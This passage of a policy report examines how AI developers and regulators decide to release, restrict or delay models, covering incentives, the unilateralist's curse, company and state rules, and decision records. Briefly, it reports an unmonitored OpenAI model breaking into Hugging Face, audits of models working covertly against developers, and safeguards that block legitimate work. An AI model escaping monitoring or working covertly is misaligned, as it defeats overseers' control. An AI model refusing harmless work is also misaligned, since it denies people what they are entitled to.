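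Finally, the developer states what harm its choice will not prevent. If it chooses the trial, maintainers who fail the vetting will wait at least two months, and some clinics may close because of flaws that those maintainers would have found. There is also about a 1-in-330 chance that severe misuse will go undetected until after the public release. The developer should tell the maintainers and clinics what help it will offer, and set aside the money for it before the trial begins.

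## Making, recording and reopening the decision

The people who choose between releasing, restricting or delaying an AI system often have a stake in the result. A written record makes their mistakes easier to find, and planned reviews make them easier to correct.

### Developers can profit from either choice

A developer can profit from keeping a model exclusive. Commey lists the gains as subscription income, customers' dependence, data about how customers use the model, and control over products built on it. The developer gets these even if the restriction gives defenders no head start. But publishing the weights can also be profitable, because a free model may undercut a rival's product or become the standard that other companies build on.

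Suppose publishing a model's weights earns a developer $10 million and does $50 million of harm, of which the developer bears 10%. The developer comes out $5 million ahead, while everyone together loses $40 million. Suppose also that limiting another model to large customers earns the developer an extra $10 million but does $30 million of harm through flaws that volunteers would have fixed if they had access. The developer again gains from the more harmful choice, which this time is restriction. An assessor therefore needs to know how a company makes its money before guessing whether its estimates are biased towards release or restriction.

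One remedy is to give the estimates to people who have no stake in the answer. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), outside reviewers of the company's risk reports must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. However, Anthropic has to commission such a review only when a report both covers a model that can automate or greatly speed up AI research and leaves important information out of its public version, or when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors.

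OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organisations access to unreleased models, training data and its own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreement came as California sued the company, alleging that it had put growth ahead of safety. The assessors will study whether models work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect it. None of the work ITPro describes would estimate the harm to people who cannot get a model. A developer could commission that estimate from a second team and pay both teams the same amount, whatever they find.

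### Regulators are blamed for what people can see

Officials who review AI models have the same personal reason to be too cautious as those who approve drugs, because the public seldom blames them for a mistaken refusal. They can be too lenient when their government wants domestic companies to win a race, or when they hope to work in the industry later.

A deadline makes it harder for officials to avoid blame by never deciding. In 1992 the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its reviews. Approvals became much faster. But in 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the agency disputed their data. A deadline for reviewing AI models should therefore allow officials a short extension if they name the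 test they are waiting for.

Officials could also publish separate estimates of the harm they expect from approval and from refusal with every decision. Journalists and legislators could then ask about the harm from refusal as easily as the harm from approval.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers with good motives can release a harmful model if each can release a similar one without the others' consent. In a 2016 paper, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. Each party estimates, with some error, whether an action would do more good than harm. Because any one party can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for all of them.

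Suppose five developers hold models whose release would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. The chance that at least one of them releases its model is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If release required at least three of the five to agree, the chance would be 0.9%. The risk of a mistaken release is most serious for open weights, because nobody can recall them afterward.

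Physicists faced a similar difficulty in 1939. Leo Szilard feared a German atomic bomb and asked colleagues abroad not to publish measurements relevant to a nuclear chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and the attempt at secrecy failed for the time being.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that parties in this position share their evidence and follow the group's judgement. If they can't talk, each can treat the others' restraint as evidence. A developer that is about to publish weights after four rivals have held back should ask what the rivals might know. Their restraint isn't proof of danger, because they may just want subscription income. A vote also gives little protection if all five developers rely on the same faulty test, and competition law may stop rivals from agreeing on release dates. A regulator or a shared testing body could collect their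 judgements instead.

The unilateralist's curse is reversed when any party can block a release, because the most pessimistic party then decides the outcome. If four offices must each approve a beneficial model and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly objecting, the model has a 59% chance of being blocked (1 − 0.8⁴). A majority vote reduces the risk of both wrongly releasing and wrongly blocking a model, though a single office may still deserve a veto over a release that could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

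Competition can also push a developer to release a model that it correctly believes to be dangerous. Anthropic says in its policy that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development. It therefore no longer promises to keep its own risk at an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals do.

Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, or strong evidence that every relevant competitor can argue convincingly that its own models are safe. Neither promise applies if one close rival is careless, which is when competition does the most damage. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in any circumstances (Anthropic, 2026), but rivals can't rely on it to do so.

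Rules that bind all the leading developers would address this more directly. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a proposal to require every developer to show that its safeguards work before exceeding an agreed level of capability. OpenAI has not specified the level or how a developer would pass the check.

### What the current rules require developers to weigh

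Company policies, laws and official guidance can usefully be compared on three points: whether a developer must estimate the harm that releasing a model could do, whether it must estimate the harm of withholding it, and whether it must consider what its rivals are doing.

Anthropic's policy comes closest to covering all three. Every three to six months, the company must publish a report on catastrophic risks that explains whether the benefits of its models justify those risks. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic defends its decision partly on the grounds of marginal risk, it must also compare itself with competitors and analyse the benefits of continuing. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major part, the board and the trust must approve the report, instead of only the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

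This is a sensible safeguard against an argument that can excuse almost anything. But a benefits analysis written to justify going ahead does not show who loses when Anthropic refuses. The policy also sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that might sabotage people's work, and for automated research, but none for hacking. Anthropic could add one, but it does not currently have to assess a model that finds software flaws against a hacking threshold.

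OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harms from hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, a provision highlighted in *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, announce the change, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to estimate what people lose when it withholds a model.

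The framework may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page include no replacement.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. It excludes risks from information that people could already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't dismiss a danger because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. This partly avoids the problem of the baseline rising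 with each release.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An early version would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but late amendments brought the law close to California's. Neither law requires developers to estimate the harm of withholding a model, and neither would cover the 35 additional clinic closures in the earlier example if many small attacks caused them.

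Companies can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must explain that judgement to the EU's AI Office, describe how they reached the decision and name the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. Those conditions are close to a list of reasons for reopening the decision. Signatories may study rivals' models as part of the analysis, but they need not estimate who would be harmed if they held a model back.

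NIST has also drafted voluntary guidance on the misuse of powerful models. Commey notes that the second draft calls for attention to marginal risk. A developer that follows it will therefore consider what other tools already make possible.

| Rules | Harm from release | Harm from withholding | Rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Required for catastrophic risks | Partly, through the benefits of going ahead | Required if Anthropic relies on marginal risk |
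| OpenAI's framework | Required for severe harms in three areas | Not required | Can justify weaker safeguards |
| California's SB 53 | Required for catastrophic risks | Not required | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Required for the gravest risks | Not required | Not required |
| EU Code of Practice | Required of companies that sign | Not required | Possible evidence |
| NIST's draft on misuse | Recommended | Not required | Recommended, as part of marginal risk |

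Companies have little commercial reason to notice losses to volunteer maintainers, patients and people abroad, because those losses hardly affect their income. A defender of these rules can reply that they exist to prevent disasters and that companies already have a reason to notice lost customers, but this is a fair reply only for people who would pay. A regulator could account for the other losses by asking for one additional page whenever a developer restricts or delays a model, without changing the limits on dangerous releases.

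### A one-page decision record

A developer could record all its decisions on the same one-page form. Commey suggests listing the time horizon, the groups affected, how likely each group is to get the capability if it is restricted and if it is released, the evidence behind those estimates, and what would lead the developer to reopen the decision. The form should also include any dissent, the harm that remains and a way to appeal.

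The example below continues the hypothetical choice between release, a two-month trial, restriction and delay. Losses use the same scale as before. The ranges cover chances of severe misuse from 1% to 8%, with a best estimate of 3%.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision and owner | Who may use the flaw-finding model from 1 March; the head of safety decides |
| Options | Release with safeguards; two-month trial with vetted users, then release; restriction; six months' delay |
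| Horizon | Two years |
| Groups affected | Vetted and excluded defenders, small clinics, patients, people abroad, skilled and casual attackers |
| Expected losses | Release 16 (10–31); trial 18 (16–24); restriction 34 (32–38); delay 60 (60–61) |
| Rule, fixed in advance | Reject any option with more than a 1% chance of losing over 250 units, then choose the lowest expected loss |
| Choice | The trial |
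| Dissent | One reviewer doubts that the trial would reveal severe misuse nine times in ten |
| Remaining harm | Excluded maintainers wait two months; there is a 0.3% chance that severe misuse goes unnoticed until after release |
| Mitigation | Paid help with repairs for the 50 most exposed clinics, starting before the trial |
| Appeal | Rejected applicants, hospital groups and outside researchers; somebody who took no part in the decision answers within ten working days |
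| Expiry | 30 April; the service opens to everyone unless the trial has revealed severe misuse |

The choice of the trial could change within the estimated ranges. If the chance of severe misuse were only 1%, immediate release would meet the limit and have a lower expected loss than the trial (9.8 compared with 15.8). No figure in the range makes restriction or delay better than the trial, so the most useful further work would be to refine the estimate of the chance of severe misuse.

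The dissent identifies another weakness. If the chance of severe misuse were 8%, the trial would have to reveal such misuse at least seven times in eight, instead of two times in three, to meet the limit. A reader could not learn this from a record that said only "approved". The dissenting reviewer should write the objection personally, before the decision is final, because a summary by the winning side is likely to soften it.

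The right to appeal matters most to people who had no say in the original decision. Anthropic's policy gives employees several ways to report that the company has broken its own rules and protects them from retaliation, but it gives outsiders no way to argue that the company has wrongly refused access. A company could not hear an appeal from every disappointed customer, but it could let organisations appeal on behalf of a whole group and require them to bring evidence missing from the original record.

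### What should reopen a decision

A sound decision can become wrong within a few months. Commey recommends a fresh review when a foreign developer publishes comparable weights, when running a model becomes much cheaper, when users remove its safeguards, or when promised protections fail to appear. Evidence that safeguards block legitimate work should also prompt a review. The tests below are examples, and each developer would have to choose its own figures.

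| Event | A test to write down in advance | What the review may change |
|---|---|---|
| New substitute | A downloadable model finds 90% of the flaws that the restricted one finds in a fixed set of programs | Wider access, if the restriction no longer delays attackers |
| Fall in cost | The price of scanning a typical program with an existing substitute halves | The estimates for casual attackers and small clinics |
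| Failed safeguards | Somebody bypasses them and the developer has no remedy within 48 hours | Narrower access, or a temporary withdrawal |
| Promised repairs not made | Maintainers have repaired fewer than half of the serious flaws by day 60 | More money for repairs, or different defenders |
| Blocked legitimate use | Safeguards refuse over 2% of a sample of harmless security requests, or lock out a responder during an attack | Looser safeguards, or an exception for some users |

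When maintainers miss their target, the reviewer has to find out why before choosing between more time, more money and an end to the delay. Patients are still exposed, which seems to favour a longer wait, but waiting longer will only prolong the harm if the maintainers have stopped working on repairs.

Reviews also need to start quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that test results from "the past few days" led the company to conclude that it could not rule out the highest level of hacking ability in its Astra model. The company announced this the next day. A company that reviewed its decisions only every six months could have kept using such a model under safeguards designed for a weaker one. Anthropic's policy allows the company up to 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly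 greater risks than any it has analysed before.

Too many triggers would make reviews routine. If a developer sets five and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in any month, there will be at least one false alarm in about 23% of months. When a trigger goes off, a reviewer could first spend a day checking whether the event is real and relevant, and start a full assessment only if it is both.

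### Expiry dates and emergency access

A trigger for reopening a decision works only if somebody notices the event. An expiry date covers events that everybody misses, because the decision lapses unless its supporters renew it. Without an expiry date, excluded users have to prove that a restriction is no longer needed, even though the developer holds most of the evidence.

What happens on the expiry date should depend on whether the developer can undo it. A restriction on a hosted model can expire automatically, since the developer can reduce access again if problems follow. Weights should not become public by default, because the developer cannot recall them, so the expiry date should require a new decision. Permission to keep offering a risky service can also expire, and the service then stops until the developer renews the permission.

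Expiry dates can become a formality. The US Congress passed some of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers with end dates, then repeatedly renewed them. A developer can make this less likely by requiring new evidence for each renewal and having a different person approve the second renewal.

Some users can't wait for a review. A hospital under cyberattack may need a restricted model within the hour to analyse malicious code. Commey describes two ways to prepare. The hospital or a national response team can keep a vetted model on its own machines, behind its own security. Or the company that hosts a restricted model can offer an emergency mode to responders it has already identified.

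The emergency mode suits organisations without the hardware and staff to run their own model, but it gives attackers a reason to steal a responder's account. Commey recommends limiting each authorisation to a single case, keeping the work in an isolated environment, recording it in logs that nobody can secretly alter, and reviewing it afterwards. He also recommends testing whether the system can withstand stolen credentials. The company should rehearse with records of an old attack. Otherwise, a responder may discover during a real attack that the emergency mode refuses malicious code, and be in the same position as Hugging Face was.

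### Scoring a decision when nobody saw the alternative

A bad outcome doesn't prove that a decision was bad. In experiments published in 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people judged the same medical decision more harshly when the patient died than when the patient recovered. Reviewers of a decision about an AI system should therefore read the original record and judge whether the choice was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, before they learn what happened.

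They can then score the forecasts in the record. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between each forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose an assessor gave an 80% chance that maintainers would meet their repair target, a 30% chance that a rival would publish comparable weights, and a 90% chance that the safeguards would survive two months of testing. The maintainers met the target, no rival published and the safeguards failed. The score is (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.81) / 3, or about 0.31. Lower scores are better, so the assessor did worse than someone who answered 50% every time, who would score 0.25. Three forecasts are too few to judge an assessor, but 50 would begin to show whether the assessor's confidence is justified.

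OpenAI could have learned from such a record. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing power, according to Constantin. If staff had recorded how likely they thought an escape was, reviewers could now check whether the same people underestimate other risks.

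Forecasts about what happened leave out the option that nobody took. A reviewer can estimate part of the loss from delaying a model by later running it on real cases. Suppose criminals broke into 40 clinics during the delay. The reviewer gives the model the software as it was before each attack, and in 24 cases it finds the flaw that the criminals used. If suppliers and clinics would have fixed a quarter of these flaws in time, earlier release might have prevented six break-ins. The true number may be lower, because some criminals would have found another way in. The reviewer also has to estimate the attacks that release would have made possible, using testers with criminals' skills or records from a rival that released a similar model, and subtract them.

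Companies' existing reviews mostly address easier questions than whether a decision was right. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had completed one set of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. Its current policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company followed its procedures. The company also reviews whether certain decisions to use a model internally still look reasonable given new information. Extending this review to models it restricted or delayed would help it learn from excessive caution as well as excessive confidence.

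Regulators also need a way to learn from their refusals. Lenders face the same problem with rejected applicants, and some approve a few at random to see whether they repay. A regulator could likewise approve a random few of the hosted models that narrowly fail its test, provided the worst likely harm is small and the developer can withdraw them.

### Signs of a poor assessment

A reader can spot some faults in the record without technical knowledge. If it covers only one option, the writer was probably justifying a decision that had already been made. The reader can ask for the estimates for the second-best option and why the developer rejected it. A developer that considered real alternatives should be able to answer the same day.

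A delay with no exit condition is another warning sign. An example of an exit condition is "until testers fail to bypass the safeguards in 200 hours of attempts, or until 1 June, when the board must decide again". "Until the model is safe" doesn't count, because nobody can tell when the developer has met it.

It also matters who estimated the benefits. Anthropic's policy lets the company count its own ability to contribute to safety research among the benefits of continuing. That benefit may be real, but Anthropic has an interest in rating it highly. A security firm that wants to use a model has a similar interest when it estimates how much defenders need it, while rivals have an interest in overstating the dangers of a competitor's release. An interested party's estimate can still go into the record if the record names the interest and an independent person has checked the figure.

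A polished record can still rest on weak evidence. Precise loss estimates mean little if one person guessed them all in an afternoon, and a dissent box that is empty in 20 consecutive records suggests that people have stopped objecting. An auditor can check the evidence by choosing one important figure and asking to see where it came from.
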